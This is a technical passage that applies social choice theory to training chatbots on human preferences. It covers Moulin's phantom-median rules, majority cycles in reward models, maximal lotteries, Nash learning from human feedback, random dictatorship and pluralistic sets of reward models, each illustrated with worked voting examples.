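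When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof, for the same reason that a rater who already scores below the median can't lower it by exaggerating. Moving a vote further from the median on the same side leaves the median unchanged, and moving it to the other side can only push the median further from the voter's favourite.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the rules that use only people's favourites on a fixed line, treat everyone alike, and give nobody a reason to lie. Every such rule takes the median of the real favourites and some phantom votes, which the designer fixes in advance. With n people, n − 1 phantoms are enough if the rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Groups cannot gain by lying together either. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, explain that majority voting with n − 1 phantom rankings also meets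 all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

The phantoms give the designer a lot of influence. In the repaired example, 30 people favour A, 45 favour B and 25 favour C. Add 99 phantoms, each at one end of the line, and choose the 100th of the 199 votes:

| Phantoms at A | Phantoms at C | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 99 to 75 | C |
| 25 to 69 | 74 to 30 | B |
| 70 to 99 | 29 to 0 | A |

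With 70 phantoms at A, the chatbot takes a stance on abortion even though 70 of the 100 people would prefer it to set out both sides. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite, and everyone has an equal vote, but the designer has in effect decided that 30 votes are enough for A. If all 100 people agree, they can still outvote the 99 phantoms.

Phantoms can also make a rule fairer to minorities. Suppose 100 people are deciding how often a chatbot should add a health warning, and 70 say "always" while 30 say "never". The ordinary median is "always". Adding 99 evenly spread phantoms, at 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, moves the median to 70% of the time, which matches the share of people who said "always". *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports a proof by Freeman and colleagues that, for dividing a budget along one dimension, evenly spread phantoms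 give the only strategyproof rule that is continuous, treats everyone alike and is proportional in this way.

These results depend on the designer choosing the right line. In the original three-group example, suppose the designer uses the line A, B, C and takes the median of the 100 favourites. B wins, but B is the last choice of the 25 people who favour C. If they claim that A is their favourite, A gets 55 votes and wins, which gives them their second choice.

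### The median voter is not a dictator

Even if the median voter always gets her favourite, she is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because an Arrow dictator is the same person in every profile, while who the median voter is depends on people's preferences.

Suppose five people choose how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their favourites are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9. The median is 5. If the person in the middle switches to 10, the result moves only to 8, because the person who wants 8 is now the median voter. A dictator would have got 10. The median voter's power also depends on having two people on each side of her. If she stays at 5 but the person who wants 8 switches to 3, the median falls to 3.

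### Votes on more than one dimension

Bluntness is only one dimension of a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are choosing how blunt and how long its answers should be, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Dana's favourite combination of bluntness and length is (40, 40), Eli's is (60, 40) and Fay's is (40, 60). Each prefers whichever combination is closest to their favourite.

No combination beats all the others any longer. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such a combination normally requires a rare kind of symmetry. With an odd number of people who all have different favourites, the winning combination must be one person's favourite, and everyone else must form pairs whose favourites lie in exactly opposite directions from it. If Fay wanted (20, 40), directly opposite Eli, Dana's favourite would win every vote. If Fay wanted (20, 41) instead, Eli and Fay would both prefer a combination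 very slightly away from Dana's favourite.

Whoever chooses the proposals can exploit this. Here is a series of votes that starts near the centre, with the distance of each proposal from each person's favourite:

| Proposal | Dana | Eli | Fay | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (46, 46) | 8.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 | Starting point |
| (53, 53) | 18.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | Eli and Fay |
| (53, 28) | 17.7 | 13.9 | 34.5 | Dana and Eli |
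| (71, 47) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 33.6 | Eli and Fay |
| (10, 47) | 30.8 | 50.5 | 32.7 | Dana and Fay |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, but all three people like the final result less than the starting point. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that when there are several dimensions, majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that everybody considers worse. The assumptions are weak, mainly that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally.

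A company that replaces its chatbot whenever most testers prefer the new version is holding a similar series of votes. Each version could beat the one before it while the chatbot drifted towards behaviour that nobody wanted.

But the person setting the agenda has this power only if they know everyone's preferences and nobody else can make a proposal. After the last vote above, all three people would vote to return to the starting point if someone proposed it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that it is much easier to move the result towards the centre than away from it. Their analysis uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half.

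In this example the yolk has a radius of about 6 and a centre near (46, 46). A proposal can beat the current one only if it is at most about 12 further from that centre. Reaching an extreme result therefore takes several carefully chosen votes, but one vote can bring the result back to the centre. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle, so the company's releases would be unlikely to drift far by accident.

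Another response is to vote on one dimension at a time. In the example, the median bluntness and the median length are both 40, so the result is (40, 40). This result is stable only while nobody can propose changing both dimensions at once, because Eli and Fay both prefer (50, 50).

Voting issue by issue works best if preferences are separable, meaning that what people want on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, points out that preferences over the criteria used to train language models often aren't separable. A very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm, so how helpful people want an answer to be depends on how harmful it is.

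Even when preferences are separable, voting issue by issue can give a result that everyone dislikes. Suppose three people vote on whether a chatbot should use jokes, emoji and follow-up questions. Each mildly likes two of these and hates the third, and each hates a different one. All three features pass by two votes to one, although everyone would prefer a chatbot with none of them.

### Restrictions under which Arrow's result survives

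When options differ along several dimensions, restricting preferences can fail to make majority rule reliable or to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Bossert and Weymark describe heavily restricted sets of preferences for which any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must still have a dictator.

The argument starts with free triples, sets of three options that people can rank in any order. Arrow's theorem applies within each free triple, so each has a dictator. If two triples share a pair of options, they must have the same dictator, because only one person can decide that pair. If a chain of overlapping triples connects all the pairs that people can disagree about, one person is the dictator on all those pairs. On any other pair, everyone has the same preference, so that preference prevails.

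In two dimensions, free triples are easy to find. Suppose people prefer points closer to their favourite. For any three points that don't lie on a straight line, the lines halfway between each pair divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking of the three points. If the points lie on a straight line, the halfway lines are parallel and create only four regions, which correspond to the four single-peaked rankings.

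Bossert and Weymark give other examples of restrictions that economists consider realistic but that don't avoid Arrow's result. One is that everyone wants more of each public good when choosing how much of two or more to provide. Another is that people rank lotteries over three or more outcomes by expected utility. A chatbot that gives A, B and C with fixed probabilities is a lottery of this kind, so allowing mixtures doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's result. They also report James Redekop's finding that any subset of these preferences that does avoid it must be very small, which severely limits how much people can disagree.

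Linear reward models already rest on a restriction of this sort. They assume that each rater's preferences come from a weighted sum of a response's features, and Hollender and Kraiczy identify restricted preference domains as the closest parallel in social choice theory. But the assumption doesn't prevent cycles. Suppose the two features are covering both sides and staying silent. B has only the first feature, C has only the second, and A has neither, so it always scores zero:

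| Group | Weight on covering both sides | Weight on silence | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 45 people | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 people | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

These weights reproduce the three-group example, including its cycle. Two features allow every ranking of three responses that don't lie on a straight line. In general, n − 1 features allow every ranking of n responses, unless the responses happen to lie in a lower-dimensional space. The embeddings in real reward models often have thousands of features, so the assumption rules out almost no rankings of a short list of responses.

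## Do preferences about AI behaviour fit such restrictions?

Nobody can stop annotators from holding rankings that produce majority cycles, so whether cycles occur in practice depends on the annotators. This matters for training because a reward model can match a group's majority preferences, giving y a higher score than z whenever a majority prefers y to z, if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assuming that no pair is tied.

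No set of scores can match a cycle, as the three-group example showed. If there is no cycle, we can always construct scores that agree with every majority. We start from any response and, whenever another response beats the current one, move to it. We can never return to a response we have left, because that would complete a cycle, so on a finite list we must stop at a response that nothing beats. We give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, giving the next highest score each time.

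Checking responses three at a time is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be reduced to a cycle of three in the same way.

The theorem concerns which scores exist, but training may not find them. In the earlier example with groups of 55 and 45, there was no cycle, but training with the standard loss still ranked B above A. A cycle can also be harmless, because if one answer beats all the others, a reward model can still put it first even when the others form a cycle.

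### How often random rankings produce cycles

Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% produced a cycle. For longer lists, they used two models of how raters form rankings. The first makes every ranking equally likely. The second, the Luce model, gives each response a weight that is the same for all raters and must stay within fixed limits however long the list gets. Each rater fills in a ranking from the top, picking the next response with a probability proportional to its weight.

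With three or more raters and n responses, both models give

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The chance of a cycle therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as responses multiply. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. With m raters it shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

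| Raters | Power of n | Effect of having 100 times as many responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | Chance of a winner falls to about 1/10 |
| 5 | −0.67 | About 1/22 |
| 101 | −0.98 | About 1/91 |
| Any even number from 4 | −1.00 | About 1/100 |

Liu and colleagues also proved that the chance still tends to zero when one response has a much larger weight than the rest, and when slightly under half of the raters rank the responses however they like. They conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences. They recommend methods that compare responses directly and can settle on a mix of answers.

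### What the probability results assume

A restricted domain rules out most rankings, but the Luce model gives every ranking some probability. Of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten responses, 512 are single-peaked on a given line, or about one in 7,000. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that three raters all fit that line is about three in a trillion. If an odd number of raters all fit it, their majority preferences could never form a cycle, however many responses the developer added. Liu and colleagues' assumptions therefore exclude the structure that would make majority rule reliable. They acknowledge that equally likely rankings can be unrealistic and offer the Luce model as a more general alternative, but it does not restrict the rankings either.

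The Luce model also makes disagreement a matter of chance. If w(y) is the weight of response y, a randomly chosen person prefers y to z with probability

w(y) / (w(y) + w(z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If the weights all differ, a majority of the whole population prefers the option with the higher weight in every pair, and a reward model can represent these majorities perfectly. Cycles arise because a small panel of raters can differ from the population by chance, and longer lists make cycles more likely.

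Suppose one response has nine times the weight of every other, so each rater has a 10% chance of preferring any given rival. With three raters, at least two prefer that rival 2.8% of the time, so on average about three rivals out of 100 beat the favourite. With 101 raters, the chance for each rival is about one in 10²⁴, and the favourite will win against any list that a developer could collect. Liu and colleagues' result still holds, because it keeps the panel fixed while the list grows without limit. They leave open what happens when both grow. Extra raters fail to help only when all weights are exactly equal, because the whole population is then tied on every pair.

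Recruiting more raters can help with cycles that arise by chance. In the three-group example, more raters in the same proportions would produce the same cycle, because the groups want different things. The Luce model contains no such groups, so it could understate the problem as well as overstate it. It also treats every response as a separate item. Someone who likes one even-handed answer about abortion will probably like its rewordings too, so 1,000 responses may amount to only a few real options. Liu and colleagues note that in practice raters usually rank only a few responses.

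### Limits on what the system can do

In *Representative Social Choice*, Tianyi Qiu looks for structure in the system's possible behaviour instead of in people's preferences. The framework considers a population and a large set of issues, which in AI training would be prompts. Asking everyone about every issue is infeasible, so the aggregation rule uses only a sample of person–issue pairs, each recording how one person ranks the possible outcomes of one issue. The rule must produce a ranking for every issue, including those outside the sample. The combination of rankings must come from a limited set, such as those a language model could learn.

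When each issue has two outcomes, majority voting works well. It picks the permitted combination of outcomes that agrees with the most sampled votes. With enough samples, that combination agrees with the whole population's votes almost as much as any permitted combination could. The number of samples needed grows with the system's flexibility, which Qiu measures by the largest set of yes-or-no issues on which the system could give every combination of answers. Halving the allowed error takes roughly four times as many samples.

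With three or more outcomes, a version of Arrow's impossibility returns. Qiu's rules treat people as interchangeable, so there can be no dictator. The conflict is between unanimity, independence, and a requirement that the rule rank one of any two outcomes above the other unless opinion on them is evenly split. Whether these conditions conflict depends on which changes the system can make to one ranking without changing anything else.

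Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be at least as reluctant to answer questions about abortion as about tax. The chatbot ranks three responses, A, B and C, where C is declining to answer. If it ranks C above another response on tax, it must do the same on abortion. It can therefore always move C up its ranking on abortion, but it can't always move C down. If we draw an arrow from one response to another whenever the chatbot can always swap them to put the first on top, arrows run from C to A and from C to B, but none run back to C. Without the company's requirement, arrows run both ways between every pair, so they form a loop through A, B and C.

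Qiu proved that if the arrows form a loop of at least three outcomes on even one issue, no rule can meet the conditions for every population. Such a loop means that the system can rank those outcomes in any order, whatever it does elsewhere, and is different from a majority cycle. In Arrow's original setting all rankings are available, so loops are everywhere.

The converse is weaker. Qiu shows only that, for any pattern without loops, at least one set of permitted combinations with those arrows has a suitable rule, so a particular system without loops might still face the impossibility.

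When a language model can learn almost any behaviour, majority preferences about its behaviour probably contain cycles on most contested questions. Qiu suggests that habits from earlier training, such as default answers or treating similar cases alike, can limit what a model can learn later. Such a limit helps by preventing the system from expressing some collective rankings, but it does not change anyone's preferences, so any majority cycles remain.

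### How many dimensions people disagree on

A real reward model has thousands of features, so it can produce almost any ranking of a short list. However, people might differ from one another in only a few ways, which would greatly restrict their preferences.

Suppose every rater scores a response as

(1 − t) × helpfulness + t × caution

and raters differ only in t, which runs from 0 to 1. As t rises, the gap between the scores of any two responses changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign only once. Lining raters up by t therefore separates those who prefer one response from those who prefer the other. This is the single-crossing condition, and it rules out cycles with an odd number of raters, even if they compare 10,000 responses. The same argument works with thousands of features, as long as the raters' weights all lie along one straight line.

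This protection can fail when people disagree along just two dimensions. The weights that reproduced the three-group example do not lie on a line. Even raters who differ only in how they trade off helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can disagree along two dimensions, because three criteria involve two separate trade-offs.

Better data would not fully solve the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that if comparisons are spread evenly enough, a linear reward model will respect unanimous preferences, but it can still contradict the majority ranking even when that ranking has no cycles.

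*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) gives a way to count the dimensions. It represents each item by several attributes and decides each comparison by a vote across them. A standard matrix technique then shows how much variation each dimension explains. The paper predates the use of RLHF on chatbots, but developers could apply the method to their feedback data. If one dimension accounted for nearly all the disagreement, that would strengthen the case for majority rule.

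There is some indirect evidence that preferences on political questions are single-peaked on a line from left to right, because such preferences would produce the pattern of average approval that Stray and colleagues found. But averages can hide people who rank balanced answers last, like the 25 in the three-group example, and adding the option of silence might introduce a second dimension.

### Cycles in feedback data

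Researchers can detect majority cycles only when several people compare the same three or more responses. In the basic form of RLHF, one person ranks the responses to each prompt, so there is no majority to examine. Cycles in a single judge's choices are easier to count, and several researchers have counted them for language models that judge responses in place of people.

According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. A judge choosing at random in all three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also tested LLaMA3 models for such inconsistency on two public feedback datasets, varying the order of the answers to limit bias towards the first one.

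These figures don't measure how often majority preferences among people form cycles. Everyone in the three-group example has consistent preferences, and the cycle appears only when we combine their votes. Inconsistent judges can also produce a consistent majority if their errors cancel out.

The two cases may still be related. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one model's cycles can come from mixing several consistent rankings. A model might rank three options A, B, C on some occasions and B, C, A on others. Pooling its choices would then resemble pooling the votes of a divided population, and treating the cycles as random error would miss this pattern.

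The way researchers prepare a dataset can also leave it with too many or too few cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately created cycles by using different criteria for different comparisons, so that one answer might beat another on honesty but lose to a third on helpfulness. Its four datasets of 216 to 363 examples can be used to test whether a model can represent cycles, but not to estimate how common cycles are.

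By contrast, the pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for inconsistent groups of comparisons, then corrects or reduces the weight of those that contradict a reward model trained to agree with people. This makes sense if the inconsistency is a mistake, but if it comes from a conflict of values, the correction favours one side. In the three-group example, reversing the 55-to-45 majority for A over B would make B the Condorcet winner, and a later search of the dataset would find no cycles.

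A better test would ask many people to rank the same answers. OpenAI's exercises had participants rank four answers per prompt, which would suit this test if enough people ranked the same four. Researchers would also need to know how often majority cycles occur by chance. If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or 5.6%. With a very large number of people, the figure is about 8.8%. A 5% rate in a small panel would be weak evidence of real conflict, but the same rate in panels of 1,000 people with clear majorities would be much stronger evidence.

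### A parallel test on AI benchmarks

*Beyond Arrow* reports a test of this kind on AI benchmarks, with performance measures as the voters. Gordienko and colleagues used results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, the ranking by accuracy was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. The ranking by speed was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the ranking by length of output was GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These rankings have the same pattern as those in the three-group example and produce the same cycle. The researchers searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

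Finding a cycle somewhere is easier than finding one in a typical comparison. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 83 sets of three to five models with 42 sets of three to six measures. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% when they replaced the real rankings with random ones. The result depended heavily on which measures they combined. These are the figures for sets of three:

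| Measures | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly they match the wording of an answer, so they nearly always agree. Annotators checking facts are much like these measures. Annotators with conflicting values are more like measures of accuracy and speed, which can conflict, so preferences fit the restrictions least well where the choice of voting rule matters most. Even so, majority voting usually worked when single-peakedness failed. In another collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the restrictions that Gordienko and colleagues tested, but majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40. On a further 21, one model beat all the others, despite a cycle or tie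 among the rest.

A developer could apply Gordienko and colleagues' recommended procedure to human rankings of a chatbot's answers. The developer would first check for a restriction, then check the majority votes directly. If there are cycles, the developer looks for an option that beats every other. If there is none, the developer takes the smallest set of options that all beat everything outside the set. In the three-group example, that set is the whole list.

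The analogy is limited because a handful of measures is a much smaller electorate than the public, and researchers choose the measures. The results also vary with the questions asked. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the exam questions, using one measure each of accuracy, speed and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

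### Whether discussion makes rankings more orderly

People's preferences may become more structured after they discuss an issue. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) compared participants' preferences before and after such events and found that those preferences moved closer to single-peakedness. The paper describes this comparison as the first empirical test of the idea that deliberation can protect against majority cycles.

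The gains were larger on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues also found that growing agreement did not fully explain the gains. People can come to see the options as lying on the same line and still want different outcomes.

One way to measure closeness to single-peakedness is to find the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. In the three-group example this share is 75%, because everyone except the 25 fits the line A, B, C. If discussion persuaded six of the 25 to switch to C, B, A, the fewest needed to end the cycle, the share would rise to 81%.

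Getting closer to single-peakedness does not always remove a cycle, however. Suppose 49 people rank the options A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The rankings of 98% of people are single-peaked when the options are placed on a line in the order A, B, C, but A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49. When two large groups are almost equal in size, a few people whose rankings don't fit the line can create a cycle.

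The evidence from Deliberative Polls concerns public policy and may not carry over to chatbots. Annotators usually compare answers on their own, without briefings or discussion. If deliberation also helps more with less prominent issues in AI, it should help most with questions people have rarely considered, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, and least with familiar ones such as abortion. Before-and-after comparisons also make it hard to separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials.

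Critics object that agreeing on a line is itself demanding, and can exclude people who understand the issue differently. Whoever writes the briefing could also influence which answer wins, because the winner in the three-group example depends on how the cycle is removed. A briefing that framed the question as how neutral the chatbot should be might lead to B, while one that started with whether it should discuss abortion at all might lead to A.

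## Can lotteries or several models settle majority cycles?

When majorities form a cycle, any answer that a chatbot always gives would lose a majority vote to some other answer. But the chatbot can vary its answers at random or according to who is asking.

### The maximal lottery

The majority margin of one option over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. In the three-group example, the margin of A over B is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, the margin of B over C is 0.50, and the margin of C over A is 0.40. To compare an option with a lottery, we average the option's margins over A, B and C, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. A maximal lottery is one that no option or other lottery beats on this average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s.

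Suppose the chatbot gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A's average margin over this lottery is 0.10b − 0.40c, and B's is 0.50c − 0.10a. In a three-way cycle these averages must all be zero, so b = 4c and a = 5c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery is A 50%, B 40% and C 10%. The table confirms that no option beats it:

| Option | Margin from meeting A (50%) | From meeting B (40%) | From meeting C (10%) | Total |
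|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| B | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| C | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing among the options in a majority cycle is like playing rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, and a maximal lottery is the best strategy. One always exists, and a computer can find it quickly.

Near-copies cause less trouble than they do under Borda. If two exact copies of A are added, the three versions share A's 50%, while B and C keep 40% and 10%. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however small the difference.

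The lottery can also make an option less likely to win when more people come to prefer it. Suppose that two of the 25 people who rank C, A, B had originally ranked C, B, A. The lottery would then have given A a probability of about 52%, B 42% and C 6%. When those two people come to prefer A to B, A's probability falls to 50%.

People can also manipulate the lottery by misreporting their preferences. If 20 of the 45 people who rank B, C, A pretend that C is their favourite, the margin of B over C drops to 0.10 and the lottery becomes A 17%, B 67% and C 17%. All 45 then get their favourite more often and their last choice much less often.

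*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* presents the method as a way around Arrow's theorem, citing a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. They considered preferences between lotteries and did not require them to be transitive. Under their assumptions, exactly one rule satisfies unanimity and independence and treats everyone alike, and it ranks the maximal lottery first. Independence here concerns comparisons between lotteries, so a third option can still affect which lottery comes first. In the three-group example, removing C raises A's probability from 50% to 100%.

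### A majority can still take everything

If an option beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the earlier example where 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, the chatbot always gives A, which 45 people rank last.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this makes tiny majorities decisive. If 501 of 1,000 people prefer one of two answers, the chatbot always gives that answer, and if two of them change their minds, it always gives the other. Kim and colleagues prove that neither maximal lotteries nor Borda guarantees a group's favourite answer a probability equal to even a small fixed fraction of the group's share of the population.

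Minorities therefore benefit from the lottery only when there is a cycle or a tie, and their preferences alone don't determine whether there is one. In the three-group example, the 25 people who want the chatbot to stay silent get silence 10% of the time. If six of them came to prefer a balanced answer to a stance, the balanced answer would beat both other options and the other 19 would never get silence.

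### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a chatbot's whole policy in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. This model can represent a cycle because, unlike a reward model, it doesn't have to give each answer a single score.

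The chatbot then trains by self-play. It writes an answer, an opponent based on its current or earlier versions writes another, and the chatbot's reward is the estimated chance that people prefer its answer. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot!* proves that this policy is the maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random and training adds no penalty for moving away from the original model.

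Reaching the equilibrium is harder than defining it. In the three-group example, a chatbot that mostly gives B can win more often by switching to A, then to C, then back to B. Its average behaviour may settle while the latest version keeps cycling, and storing every past version of a large model takes a lot of space. Munos and colleagues reduce the cycling by training the chatbot against a blend of its current version and the model it started from. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest version then converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a different remedy.

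Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The results depended heavily on the opponent:

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against a model trained with RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% |

They say the test was not meant to show that their method is better than RLHF, because the two rely on different kinds of learned model and they had not tuned the settings carefully. The test also provides little evidence about conflicts of values, since a single language model did the judging.

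The experiments in *Jackpot!* do involve conflicting preferences but are much simpler. The researchers asked a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. In one test, two voters ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. RLHF produced red almost every time, as the Borda rule predicts, while self-play produced blue, the majority's favourite. In another test, the voters' rankings formed an evenly balanced cycle. RLHF produced a single colour, while self-play produced each colour about a third of the time.

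The cycle test is weaker evidence than it looks, because two training choices pushed the model towards an even mix, which was also the correct result. To encourage exploration, the researchers rewarded varied answers during self-play and made 10% of each training batch an even sample of the three colours. A cycle with an uneven target, such as 50%, 40% and 10%, would have been a harder test.

### Letting a random person decide

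A random dictatorship draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. In the three-group example, it gives A 30% of the time, B 45% and C 25%, so each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, so no one is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

If a lottery draws one voter and picks their favourite option, nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and then naming their real favourite gets them what they want. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three options and no limits on how people rank them, lotteries of this kind are the only strategyproof ones that respect unanimity. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) interprets this as a negative result, which makes sense because the rule ignores everything below people's first choices.

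Suppose 49 people want a chatbot to argue that abortion is wrong, 49 want it to argue that abortion is acceptable, and two want it to give both sides. The first 98 all rank "both sides" second. That answer beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so the maximal lottery always gives it, while random dictatorship gives it 2% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, however the designer weights the draw, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare for some sets of preferences.

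Proportionality also protects harmful views. If one person in 1,000 wants the chatbot to encourage violence, it would do so in about one relevant answer in 1,000, which could mean thousands of answers a day from a popular product. A language model may start out somewhat like this. *Jackpot!* compares a model trained only to predict text to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more are more likely to be drawn.

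There are practical difficulties as well:

- **Pairwise comparisons may not reveal people's favourites.** If 50 people rank A, B, C and 50 rank C, B, A, every pairwise vote is tied. The votes are also tied if 50 rank B, A, C and 50 rank C, A, B. But nobody has B as their favourite in the first case, and half the people do in the second.
- **Ties cause trouble.** People often have no preference between two similar answers. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that, with at least four people and four options, no extension of the rule to such people can treat everyone and every option alike, remain strategyproof and avoid lotteries that everyone could improve on.
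- **The draw has to be fair.** *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) notes that voters whose favourite loses may simply have to trust that it was.

Kim and colleagues try to get some of the benefits using only pairwise comparisons. Their method works out which shares of favourites are consistent with the votes. If 30% of people have A as their favourite, A must get at least 30% in every pairwise vote, so A's lowest vote share is the most its share of favourites can be. In the three-group example, the lowest vote shares for A, B and C are 30%, 45% and 25%. These add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares of favourites. When the votes leave several possibilities open, the method still guarantees each group's favourite some fraction of that group's share and limits what a group can gain by lying. Developers can also adjust it to favour the Condorcet winner.

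All these lotteries make a chatbot less consistent. If it draws from the maximal lottery in the three-group example for each answer, someone who asks the same question twice has a 58% chance of getting two different kinds of answer. Drawing once per user would fix that, but two users could still get different kinds of answer purely by chance.

### Several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and keep the disagreement between them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models preferring the first matches the share of annotators who do. Three models, each with one group's ranking, weighted 30%, 45% and 25%, would reproduce the example's cycle exactly.

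Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of annotators. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, so they add models one at a time, training each on the previous models' errors. On four public datasets, two to four models matched annotators' votes better than any single reward model could, even one that always agreed with the majority. The gains levelled off at around six models.

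A small set of models can still fail to represent some people. With only two models in the three-group example, the most accurate pair gives 63% of the weight to a model that ranks the options B, C, A and 37% to one that ranks them A, C, B. The pair's average squared error is 0.017, compared with 0.152 for the best single ranking. But nobody in the example holds the ranking A, C, B, and neither model puts C (silence) first, although 25 people do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's votes on pairs of options doesn't guarantee matching their first choices from a longer list.

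They also prove that removing the models that disagree most with the population does limited damage to calibration. This could remove a model that endorses violence, but disagreement is a poor measure of harm because a harmless religious minority with unusual views could disagree with the population just as much.

Once it has several models, a developer can use them in different ways:

- **Sample one for each answer.** This resembles a random dictatorship, with the same problem of inconsistency.
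- **Show several answers, or merge them into one.** In the 55-to-45 example, showing both A and B would give everyone their favourite. Drawing two answers from the maximal lottery would not help, because both would be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that drawing more answers from a Nash policy doesn't reach its goal for serving diverse users, and trains for sets of answers instead. Silence doesn't fit on such a list, however. A chatbot that argues for a position and also offers to say nothing has not stayed out of the debate.
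- **Pick the model that matches the user.** The answers are then more consistent for each person, but the developer has to know or infer what the user wants.

Halpern and colleagues don't recommend mirroring the population on highly contested questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that an answer that seems neutral can still frame the issue in a biased way.

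### Personalised models

Personalisation goes further and adapts the chatbot to each user. In the three-group example, it could give all 100 people their first choice, so the cycle would no longer matter if they cared only about their own conversations. Developers rarely have enough data to train a separate model for each person, but they can train shared components and use a few comparisons from each user to estimate how much weight that user gives each component.

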